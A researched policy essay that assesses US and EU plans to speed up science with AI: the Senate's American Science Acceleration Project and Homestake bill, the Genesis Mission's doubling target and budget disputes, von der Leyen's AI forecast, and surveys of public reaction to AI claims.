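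The senators' evidence that such speeds are possible is thin. *Heinrich, Rounds Seeking Public Input on Initiative to Accelerate Advancements*, a press release from Heinrich's office, cites "10- to 50-fold improvements in drug design, materials screening and clean-energy development". OpenMined, one of the endorsers, gives even larger figures, from 10 to 1,000 times, but applies them only to "the computational steps" of such work. The other steps would still limit the overall speed. The press release also expresses hope for fusion power on the grid before 2030, which would require building a power station, however good the computing is.

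### How to measure the speed of science

The senators set the goal of a tenfold speedup before they had a way to measure it. They knew this, since one of their questions asked which objective metrics of the speed of scientific innovation already existed and which would have to be created. They kept the replies private, so the public has seen only those that respondents chose to publish.

In *The American Science Acceleration Project*, Matt Hourihan (2025) answered for the Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading research universities. He pointed out that scholars had worked on the question for years, and listed possible indicators, including citations, new drug treatments, start-ups based on research and the hiring of young scientists. He also warned that funding cuts and staff upheavals threatened the federal offices with the expertise to measure such things.

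The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to Senators Heinrich and Rounds Regarding the American Science Acceleration Project* proposed surveys of how widely laboratories use AI and how many scientists are skilled in it. The center is part of ITIF, a think tank that generally favours faster adoption of technology. The surveys would be fairly easy to run, but they would measure only a possible cause of faster science, so they could show great success even if science got no faster.

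Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", said in *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025) that the use of AI across 20 scientific fields had quadrupled in a decade, while most indicators suggested that genuine progress had slowed. They asked the senators to measure progress itself rather than the number of papers or the speed of research.

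Suppose scientists publish 100 papers a year, of which 10 are important, and AI raises the total to 1,000, of which 12 are important. A government that counted papers would conclude that it had met its tenfold target, even though progress, measured by important papers, had grown by only a fifth.

Data & Society's *Response to the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) Request for Information* (2025) noted that scientists have traditionally trusted a result when others could reproduce it, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Counting successful replications would therefore also be an unreliable measure.

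None of these four replies includes a figure for how fast American science was in 2025, and without one nobody can tell in 2030 whether it has become ten times faster. The senators' own drug example is probably the most usable measure anyone has suggested, although it covers only one kind of science.

### Whether faster science would be better

A tenfold speed-up might be the wrong goal even if everyone could measure it. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for part of 2022, discussed the project in a *Science* editorial, *Ten times faster is not 10 times better* (Nelson, 2025). She saw it as a reason for hope while the Trump administration was cutting research funding, but thought the senators had too narrow an idea of acceleration. Elite universities already get most of the computing power and have the staff to prepare data for AI, so speeding up the present system could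 leave other institutions further behind.

Nelson also worried about originality. When the geneticist Barbara McClintock discovered that pieces of DNA can move around within a genome, her colleagues at first rejected the idea because it contradicted their assumptions. She argues that an AI system trained on the existing literature would reproduce such assumptions. The concern is reasonable, although the example does not show that AI would do worse than people, since those who doubted McClintock were human. The danger is greater if thousands of laboratories consult the same few models, because fewer laboratories are then likely to disagree.

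Nelson challenges the fifth pillar more directly with her point about trust. She argues that American drug companies succeed because of strict safety standards, and that people will not adopt science they do not trust. The Covid vaccines give her some support. They arrived in under a year and most American adults took them, but many who refused worried that development had been rushed.

Kapoor and Narayanan go further and argue that encouraging scientists to adopt AI could slow science down. They cite a study in which researchers who used AI published 67 per cent more papers and became team leaders four years earlier. With rewards like these, they see no need for the government to add more. (Ambitious researchers may also be the first to try new tools, so AI need not have caused all of the difference.)

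Their best evidence concerns mistakes. They had collected more than 600 papers from 30 fields that made basic errors in using machine learning. One common error is to test a model on the data it was trained on, which is like giving students the exam questions in advance. They also cite a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing Covid with AI, none of which had produced a clinically useful tool. They warn that good predictions can hide a lack of understanding, as when astronomers predicted the planets' movements quite accurately for centuries while believing that everything circled the Earth.

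Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence that science has slowed is weaker. Disruptive discoveries have fallen as a share of all research, but their number stays the same if the total doubles while the share halves. They also mention surveys in which scientists rate recent advances about as highly as older ones, which suggests steady progress that requires increasing resources. And they acknowledge that the trend began before AI was in wide use.

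Supporters of the project cite the same slowdown as a reason to hurry, as RealClearPolicy's article does. Who is right depends on what is causing the slowdown. The senators' plan should help if scientists lack data and computing power, but if universities reward people for publishing a lot, better tools will mostly produce more publications.

Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, based its reply on research into everyday laboratory work. Ranjit Singh, who wrote the reply, compares the present situation with the 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map. A computer checked far more cases than people could, and mathematicians accepted the proof only after other teams rewrote the programs and ran them again. Singh expects trust in language models to be harder to establish because their answers vary. He also worries that AI could change how junior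 scientists learn their trade and make laboratories dependent on a few companies' platforms.

The variation matters less when the model's output can be tested independently. If a model suggests a different molecule each time, chemists can still make and test each one. The variation is a much bigger problem when the model's judgement is itself the evidence, as in Singh's example of a system that finds signs of disease doctors have missed.

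### What the project's supporters asked for

The Center for Data Innovation, the AAU and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced AI, all endorsed the project. Van Lente had found that promises about technology turn into requirements, and the senators invited such requirements in their request for information. Each organisation's requirements were close to what it already wanted.

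The Center for Data Innovation asked for "self-driving" laboratories, in which AI designs experiments and robots carry them out. These would be especially useful for developing new materials, because researchers often have to make and test thousands of samples to find one that works. This is one of the better proposals, since it would speed up the experiments as well as the thinking.

The center also disagreed with the senators about keeping scientists central to the workflow, which it thought could hold discovery back. Its example is weather forecasting, where the United States was the first country to base its official forecasts on computer predictions. The predictions were often wrong at first, but they improved rapidly because they were used every day, and meteorologists moved on to designing better models. Forecasters, however, find out within days whether they were right. Someone developing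 a drug or a new alloy may have to wait years, so it is riskier to hand over the work and correct the mistakes later.

The center describes two ways to cut the time from discovery to deployment tenfold: a few bold projects or many smaller improvements. Ten improvements that each cut the remaining time by a fifth would make a process about nine times as fast, but only if they kept reaching the slowest steps. The center adds that speed is a means to an end, which is close to Nelson's view.

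The universities mostly asked for money. The first recommendation in AAU's summary is to "sustain – rather than cut" the country's science base, and Hourihan supported spending $440 million a year on the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power and data. FASEB (2025), a federation of biology societies, also asked for more funding. These groups have an obvious interest in more funding, but it is hard to see how science could go ten times faster with fewer scientists. Hourihan, however, wrote only that AI tools "may eventually accelerate the pace of discovery".

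IAPS's *Response to the American Science Acceleration Project RFI* identified a different obstacle: AI systems fail unpredictably, so they are only sometimes useful for science. It recommended more research on reliability and security, a public-private consortium to work on both, and rapid grants for new researchers. AI has improved greatly since mid-2025, but people still do much of the checking outside fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the results. The time this takes cancels part of the gain.

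### One bill by the end of 2026

In April 2025, Paul Stimers, a technology lawyer, told Politico that he expected Congress to give the project "careful consideration" that year, according to Holland & Knight's *Will Congress's New AI Plan Survive Trump?* (2025). The senators promised legislation during the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. On 15 July 2026, 16 months after the launch, they introduced the project's first bill, the *Homestake AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

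The bill is much narrower than the project. It would have the Department of Energy collect plants, animals, fungi and microbes from at least five unusual or extreme places, sequence their genomes and put the results in a database for American researchers. At least one site must be a mine more than 4,500 feet deep that houses an underground science facility. The Sanford Underground Research Facility in Rounds's home state fits that description well, and its operator supports the bill.

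In *Rounds Introduces Legislation to Expedite Scientific Research on Diseases*, a press release from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds, the senators cite the Gila monster as their inspiration. This desert lizard's venom contains a hormone that helped researchers develop diabetes drugs such as Ozempic. Researchers identified the hormone in 1992, but the first drug based on it won US approval only in 2005. A genome database might help people find more such hormones, but it would do little to shorten the time from discovery to approval, which was 13 years in this case.

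The timetable does not fit the target either. If Congress passed the bill in its last weeks, the department would have until the middle of 2027 to choose the sites and could keep collecting data until about the end of 2031. Josh New of the nonprofit SeedAI, a supporter quoted in the press release, cites the decades of data collection behind AlphaFold. That history is a good reason to start now, but it also suggests the largest benefits would come well after 2030.

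The senators sent the bill to the Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, and it does not appear to have had a hearing. It specifies no amount of money, only "such sums as are necessary", which Congress would have to provide in a separate spending law. Rounds also co-sponsors Senator Todd Young's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would serve the project's data pillar by creating a central source of biological data for use with AI.

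The senators have not changed their target, which Rounds repeats in his press release. Some of the outside interest seems to have faded. SPARC, a group that campaigns for open access to research, now lists the project among its past priorities and says its goals "echo familiar patterns of ambitious congressional science initiatives". The Homestake bill also requires the new genome programme to be consistent with the Genesis Mission, the executive branch's plan for AI in science. That plan aims to double the output of American research rather than make it ten times faster.

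## The Genesis Mission: doubling the output of American research

The Trump administration's Genesis Mission has a much smaller target than the senators' project, but it is a far larger effort, involving a government department, 17 national laboratories and nearly 300 research projects. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 by executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. The order sets no target for the speed of science, but officials gave two when they presented it, one to double that speed and the other to increase it several hundred times.

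### The order and the platform

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) says the programme will use AI to "dramatically accelerate scientific discovery", strengthen national security and increase the return on public research spending. Trump compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and put it under the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, a former head of research at IBM who is now an under secretary at the department, directs the programme.

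The department's main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform. It would give researchers access to the laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models trained for particular sciences. AI agents would suggest experiments, robotic laboratories would carry them out, and the results would be used to improve the models. If this works, it will speed up some experiments as well as the thinking, as would the self-driving laboratories that the Center for Data Innovation proposed to the senators.

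Companies provide much of the AI. Twenty-four had signed on by December 2025 (Washington Technology, *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission*, 2025). They included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although two months later Trump said he had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A wider consortium had about 70 members by November 2026 (Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026). Industry had pledged $2.5 billion by then, but that includes computing time and access to models, so the total depends partly on how the companies price their own products.

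### Twice as fast, or hundreds of times

The doubling target comes from a press release of the same day, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), in which the department said it would "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". Kratsios spoke of cutting the time discoveries take from years to days. In February 2026 Gil predicted that research could one day go a hundred times faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026).

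To double in ten years, research output must grow by about 7 per cent a year. If the pace of science rises steadily to twice its old level, the decade will bring about 14 years of progress at the old pace. If science then stays twice as fast, a century of progress will take until about 2078. The goal is modest compared with what AI companies claim. In 2001 Kurzweil argued that the rate of progress was already doubling every decade, so on his theory the government would meet its target without doing anything new.

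Turning years into days is a speed-up of 365 times. Both this and the official claim of doubled output can be true of the same programme if AI speeds up only some tasks. Suppose AI does in a day what used to take a year, while everything else takes as long as before. If the accelerated tasks used to take up half the time, the whole project goes about twice as fast. But people who hear only about years turning into days could easily overestimate how much sooner a new medicine would arrive.

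Kratsios was more careful in *Science*, a July 2026 report to the president. He names three limits on what AI can do for research: the speed at which evidence comes in, the speed of physical processes such as cell division, and the institutions that fund, publish and regulate science (Kratsios, 2026). He writes of maximising "the marginal returns to intelligence", Amodei's phrase, and like Amodei he uses particle physics as an example. He also agrees with critics of the Senate project that science as a whole may not advance even if AI helps every individual scientist. He compares this to American fire policy. Putting out each small forest fire seemed like a success, but the dead wood built up and later fires were much worse.

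It is less clear what the government wants to double. In June 2026 Gil applied the goal to the country's whole "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). By Kratsios's figures, companies spend about $700 billion of that and the federal government about $200 billion. If everything the government funds became twice as productive and nothing else changed, total output would rise by only about a fifth. Most of the doubling would have to happen inside companies, many of which will buy AI whether or not the Genesis Mission exists, so the country could reach the target with very little help from the programme.

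In July the wording changed again. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gave the aim as doubling America's "R&D output". Productivity is output per dollar or per hour of work, so doubling output differs from doubling productivity whenever spending changes. A government could double output without new technology by paying for twice as much equally good research. It could also double productivity, halve spending and end up with the same output as before.

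### Has American science slowed down?

Kratsios argues that spending on research has grown while scientific productivity has fallen. In one of his examples, the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip has doubled regularly for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In farming, research effort has grown by a factor of 3 to 25 since 1969, depending on the measure, while crop yields have kept growing at about the same rate. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, has more than doubled since the 1990s without a matching increase in breakthrough treatments.

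The chip and farming examples show that progress takes more research effort than it used to, but they don't show that it has slowed. Chips kept improving very quickly for most of that time, and harvests kept growing. The need for more researchers is still a good reason to want AI, because a country can't keep multiplying its researchers by 18.

The evidence on medicines is weaker than Kratsios suggests. He writes that the number of new drugs per billion dollars has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, halving roughly every nine years. At that rate, the fall would have reached 80-fold in about 2007 and would be about 350-fold now, so either the figures are old or the trend has eased. He also says that drug approvals have "flatlined", but US regulators have recently approved about 50 new drugs a year, up from about 25 a year in the 2000s.

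If research is becoming less productive, the doubling target is much harder than it looks. Kratsios puts the decline for chips at 7 per cent a year. Ten more years at that rate would leave productivity at about 48 per cent of its present level, so AI would have to raise it roughly fourfold to reach double today's level. The figure for drugs would be similar if the old trend resumed.

Kratsios considers whether scientists have already made the easy discoveries. He replies that people have often thought so just before a breakthrough. He recalls that a professor told the young Max Planck that physics was nearly complete, and Planck's work later helped start quantum mechanics. But he cites only fields that revived, which doesn't show that most mature fields will.

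Kratsios mostly blames bureaucracy. Between 1991 and January 2025 the government added at least 270 requirements to research grants, and he says paperwork takes up nearly half of scientists' working hours. If so, eliminating it would almost double their time for research. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, doubling research effort raises the pace of progress by a factor of 1.7. Nobody could abolish all the paperwork, and some of it prevents fraud or protects patients. But if Kratsios is right, the government could get a good part of the way to its target by cutting paperwork, without any AI.

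### More science from smaller budgets

Critics object that the government wants to speed up science while cutting the money for it. The president's 2027 budget request would cut funding for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research in most fields, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a science official under President Biden, called the Genesis grants "a good thing to do" but worried about this cut (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). He thinks the country needs both Genesis and the NSF, because future advances in AI may come from biologists and mathematicians as well as from AI specialists.

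The objection is strong even if the Genesis Mission succeeds on the government's own terms. If the foundation had $4.0 billion and everything it funded became twice as productive, it would get as much research as $8.0 billion buys at today's productivity. That is less than it gets now, so the whole gain would go toward making up for the cut.

Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, also disputes the premise that budgets have been rising. He told Axios, in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), that public spending on research had been falling for four decades. He and Kratsios could both be right, because federal research budgets have grown in dollars while shrinking as a share of the economy. Dollars after inflation are more relevant for judging whether scientists give good value, while the share of the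 economy is a better guide to how high a priority the country gives to research.

In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the mission from over 15 agencies. But Kratsios told a House committee that the money would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge is therefore mostly a decision about how to use existing budgets, and the proposed cut to the NSF alone would remove nearly as much in one year.

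In reply, an NSF representative told Liu that the two agencies' work was complementary. Kratsios told the committee that fewer grants now aim at groundbreaking ideas, and that the foundation must be "more deliberative" about what it funds. When members asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, he said he was not aware of the details. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, and has repeatedly asked Congress for more.

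The best of these replies is about ambition. If the government funds a lot of unimportant work, it could spend less and lose little, provided it can tell in advance which work is unimportant, which is hard. Kratsios's report praises long grants that tolerate early failure, but those are hard to combine with a budget that falls by half. Smaller budgets would also produce less of the data AI needs, since public money paid for many of the experiments behind AlphaFold.

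The government's choice of fields is a further difficulty, because it does not suggest that cures are the first priority. In July the NIH's director said that patients "cannot afford to wait decades" for discoveries. McKenzie (2026) reports in *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* that the day before, Kratsios and the White House budget director had told agencies to put physical science ahead of life science in their 2028 plans. They want more engineers and physicists for work on AI and nuclear power, which is a defensible choice.

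Congress may not agree to the cuts. It gave the NSF about $8.8 billion for 2026, and Senate appropriators, unlike those in the House, have proposed a modest increase for 2027.

### The first year

The order set deadlines for the Secretary of Energy. Several were for internal work that the department did not have to publish, so outsiders can't easily check whether it was done on time.

| Task | Deadline | Public evidence |
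|---|---|---|
| List at least 20 national challenges | 23 January 2026 | The department had more than 20 by March, when it invited applications |
| Identify available computing power | 22 February 2026 | The order does not require publication |
| Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more | 24 March 2026 | The order does not require publication |
| Review robotic laboratories | 22 July 2026 | The order does not require publication; in October the department funded four robotics test sites |
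| Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge | 21 August 2026 | The department showed a video of it on 22 July |
| Report to the president on progress | 24 November 2026 | The order does not require publication |

The July demonstration came a month early, but it was a pre-recorded video and disappointed some of the audience (FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026)). As FedScoop describes it, the video was mostly about access. Researchers can sign in once, choose an AI model and start work without waiting for their institution to buy it. An official at Oak Ridge National Laboratory said the single sign-in had been an administrative challenge as well as a technical one. Easier access is a real improvement, but it is still far from AI and robots running experiments in a closed loop.

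On the same day the department chose 278 teams for funding. Gil had told Axios that it received a record number of proposals, more than 5,000. Applications closed on 28 April, so the department chose the teams in less than three months, whereas Kratsios complains that some NIH grants take up to 20 months. This fast selection is probably the programme's clearest acceleration so far. But the department rejected about 94 per cent of the proposals, and if all of them, including the successful ones, took one person a month each to write, scientists spent more than 400 years of work on the competition.

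Most of the July awards went to small teams, with $500,000 to $750,000 each. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 larger ones from October, worth $159 million, and gives a total of 297 projects. One group at the University of California San Diego will make a database of RNA structures five times larger so that AI can learn from it. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed computer model of its experimental fusion machine. Projects like the RNA database address the shortage of data that drug researchers complain about, and could be useful even if AI improved no further.

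By then the department was calling its AI "Super Intelligence", whereas in July it had described the first awards as "AI-driven". The projects, as described, don't require superintelligence in the usual sense, so the change in wording looks more like promotion than a technical development.

According to Wilkinson, both chambers of Congress rejected the administration's request to set aside $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in 2027. A Senate draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. In early December Congress had not passed a final budget, and the department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Gil said in November that the programme was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". He also wants Congress to write the mission into law, because a later president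 could cancel an executive order.

He had promised early in the year to show "quite a lot of results this year" (FedScoop). So far the department can point mainly to the platform, the awards and the partnerships, including a $1 billion agreement with Japan. In October Gil said that the teams with larger awards had "already demonstrated what is possible", but the department's descriptions of their projects are almost entirely about what they will do. This is unsurprising, since most teams were chosen only in July and Gil calls the mission "a decade-long endeavor". But nobody yet has evidence that the programme has made American research more productive.

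Some of Gil's other goals will be easier to judge. In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), he promised quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within ten years. The quantum computers are due seven years before the deadline for doubling research output.

### Assuming a speed-up or testing it

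Earlier American plans were more cautious about numbers. *Supercharging Research*, published by President Biden's council of science advisers in April 2024, expected AI to transform many fields but set no target for speed. It recommended sharing computing power and data widely. It also suggested using research to try out and study different ways of working with AI, rather than automating as much as possible. The advisers were optimistic that AI could speed up research but considered it an open question how to achieve this.

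Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the Genesis order cites, expects AI to transform science, but warns that AI's predictions are of little use unless scientists can also do more experiments. It therefore proposes automated laboratories, better scientific datasets and a programme to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land, an idea close to the senators' Homestake bill. The plan at least identifies what would have to change for science to speed up, but it includes no way to measure by how much it did.

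The European Union's strategy for AI in science, published in October 2025, aims to double yearly investment in AI under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, to more than €3 billion. The European Commission is also setting up RAISE, a virtual institute that pools computing power, data and researchers. The spending target can be checked against the accounts, but there is no agreed measure for checking whether American research productivity has doubled. The Commission is also assuming that the investment will speed up science, and it could meet its spending target even if that didn't happen.

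Britain has gone furthest towards testing whether AI improves science. Its *AI for Science Strategy* of November 2025 offers up to £137 million and begins with a mission to speed up drug discovery, so it too is based on the belief that AI will help. But the government already had a metascience unit, which studies how research works and how best to fund it. The unit pays researchers to investigate how AI is affecting science, including whether it makes science better or mostly produces more papers.

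Kratsios cites the British unit in his report and wants American agencies to set up their own, with authority to run controlled experiments on how they award grants. In October 2026, nearly a year after setting the doubling target, the Energy Department announced a metascience initiative. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026) describes the initiative's purpose as advancing that target. The department has not said whether the initiative will also check if the mission is on course to meet it.

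The Genesis competition would have been a good opportunity to test whether AI increases scientific discovery. With about 18 proposals for every award, reviewers probably rated many of them almost equally. The department could have drawn lots among those, given the winners access to the platform, and compared the two groups' discoveries a few years later. It would have had to separate the effect of the AI from that of the grant, perhaps by giving some teams the money without the platform. The department could still do this in a later round, at very little extra cost.

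## The European Commission's 2025 forecast, and how audiences react to such claims

The European Union's strategy for AI in science assumes that AI will speed up research. Five months before the strategy came out, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, forecast how soon AI would approach human reasoning. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (20 May 2025), she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She then said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

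Her forecast concerns the arrival of something like human-level AI, which Amodei and others treat as the condition for faster progress. She made no forecast about cures or the speed of science, so this is not a compressed-progress claim. Someone could accept her date and still think that clinical trials will keep medicine slow.

### From "some expect" to "we expect"

Von der Leyen was asking for a more flexible budget. The EU allocates 90 per cent of its money at the start of each seven-year period, which she thought left too little for surprises such as AI and natural disasters. Her argument did not need a date for the AI's arrival, and the one she gave did not suit it very well, because the next budget begins more than a year later, in 2028.

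Von der Leyen had been more cautious in February. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." In May she gave much the same date but said "we" instead of "some", so her audience could reasonably take the forecast as the Commission's own assessment.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the statement. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four experts. Three were Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, who has won the Turing Award,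 the highest honour in computer science.

Amodei's statements at the time claimed more for AI's abilities than von der Leyen's did, but were less definite about the date. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes him as saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said his "country of geniuses" would "possibly" arrive in those years and almost certainly by 2030. If the Commission relied on remarks like these, it weakened the claim about ability and presented the early end of his range as the date.

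The other date, 2050, roughly matches estimates from surveys of AI researchers in the 2010s. If it came from those surveys, von der Leyen was comparing a mid-range estimate by researchers with some of the boldest predictions by company heads, which makes expert opinion seem to have moved further than it had.

### The scientists' letter

On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). In an open letter, they called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (quoted on a Czech blog by peberanek, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). They also asked her to check such claims carefully and seek impartial evidence. Within days the letter had more than 200 signatures.

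The letter criticises the Commission for relying on the three executives but does not mention Bengio. He had no AI model to sell and was already one of the best-known scientists warning about the technology, so "marketing" describes his views poorly. Still, three of the Commission's four named experts ran companies that stood to profit if people believed the forecast. The ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the Commission's reply contained a link associated with ChatGPT. If officials used a chatbot to look for sources, they may have gathered some of their evidence after the speech.

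Press reports overstated von der Leyen's claim. MLex's summary says AI will reach human-level reasoning, but she said AI would "approach" it. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, describes a statement about superintelligence, a word she did not use in the speech.

A Commission spokesperson defended the general point but not the date. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports the spokesperson's reply that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". That is a good reason to want a flexible budget, and would have been a better claim for the speech than the one von der Leyen made.

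### Was the forecast right?

There is no agreed test for whether AI is approaching human reasoning, but on an ordinary reading the forecast came true in 2026. The forecast understated AI's progress in mathematics, where AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI was weaker at open-ended work, such as writing the research papers that reviewers rejected in Kapoor and colleagues' experiment.

The scientists were therefore wrong to call the statement inaccurate. But a forecast can turn out well even if the reasons for it were poor, and their complaint about the evidence was largely justified. The Commission could have surveyed researchers or consulted independent forecasters, then published a range of dates. The scientists also took a shortcut, however, when they dismissed the executives' claims because the executives had a financial interest.

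Amodei's stronger prediction, about AI that outdoes almost everyone at almost everything, has until the end of 2027.

### What alarming headlines do

A common objection to talk of catastrophe is that it distracts people from the harm AI already does. The journal *Nature* made this objection in a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. In 2024 the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read five headlines with short introductions about threats to human existence, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, depending on their group. A control group read none. The table shows how much the headlines about existential threats changed people's ratings.

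| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1 to 10 | not measured | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of present harms, 1 to 10 | not measured | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

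The significance labels are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Reading about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently make them worry less about present harms. Only the second study, where that worry fell by 0.42, suggests that catastrophe distracts people from present harms, and the larger third study did not reproduce the fall. Judging from the published figures, any fall in the third study was probably smaller than 0.2 points out of ten.

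This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a participant can rate both risks high, but a parliament that spends a month on one has a month less for the other. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines, not of several years of them.

### What early dates and promises do

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether an early date makes people demand action. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, with the change due in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group got no date. According to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), the earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job losses. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic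 income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern a little but did not change views on policy.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the most distant forecast, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. If that explanation is right, people may dismiss a very early forecast even if it turns out to be correct. But with about 600 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points in support for a policy. People who were unmoved by the 2026 forecast in early 2024 might also react differently now that they have seen what AI can do.

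Promises may have more effect on policy views than dates do. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an online experiment with a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Those who read that AI would be good for the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. Critics fear that promises of cures will have the same two effects. The experiment was about the environment, though, and a promise to cure cancer might be more persuasive or harder to believe.

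### Trust and pace in 2026

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held this view in February, while 19 per cent thought the pace was about right, 2 per cent thought it was too slow and 16 per cent were unsure. In a late September poll of 2,140 adults, 64 per cent said too fast, a quarter said about right and 8 per cent said too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

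Excluding people who were unsure, the share saying "too fast" was 75 per cent in February and about 66 per cent in September. The two polls handled uncertainty differently, so they can't show that opinion stood still or that the summer's breakthroughs changed anyone's mind.

The September poll also found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, but few trusted politicians to manage it. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39 per cent said neither could be trusted, a larger share than chose either party.

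Companies are trusted no more. In a Gallup and Bentley University poll reported by Semafor, only 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Nearly four in ten thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. Among adults under 30 the share was 47 per cent, up 11 points, according to Gallup (2026). Amodei blames this on the industry's failure to deliver, whereas Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, thinks Amodei's constant talk of safety reminds people of danger. The timing is weak evidence against Gioino's view, because American attitudes improved for two years after AI company heads signed a widely reported warning about extinction in 2023, though the polls do not show what caused the later decline.

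Distrust of companies does not stop people from expecting AI to advance medicine. In a Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), 82.6 per cent expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs, but only 28.4 per cent expected human-level AI. Many people therefore accept a version of Amodei's promise without expecting the human-level AI it depends on. These views are consistent, since narrower tools such as AlphaFold can also help medicine, but expecting breakthroughs is a much weaker belief than expecting a century of medical progress in a decade.

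### Subsidy, light regulation and lack of preparation

All these studies tested members of the public, most of them American. Officials may react differently because they hear from advisers and lobbyists and have budgets to defend. The evidence about how such claims affect officials comes mainly from documents and single cases. Von der Leyen's speech, for example, shows that she knew of the forecast but not that it influenced her request for a flexible budget. She had other reasons for wanting one and would very probably have asked for it anyway.

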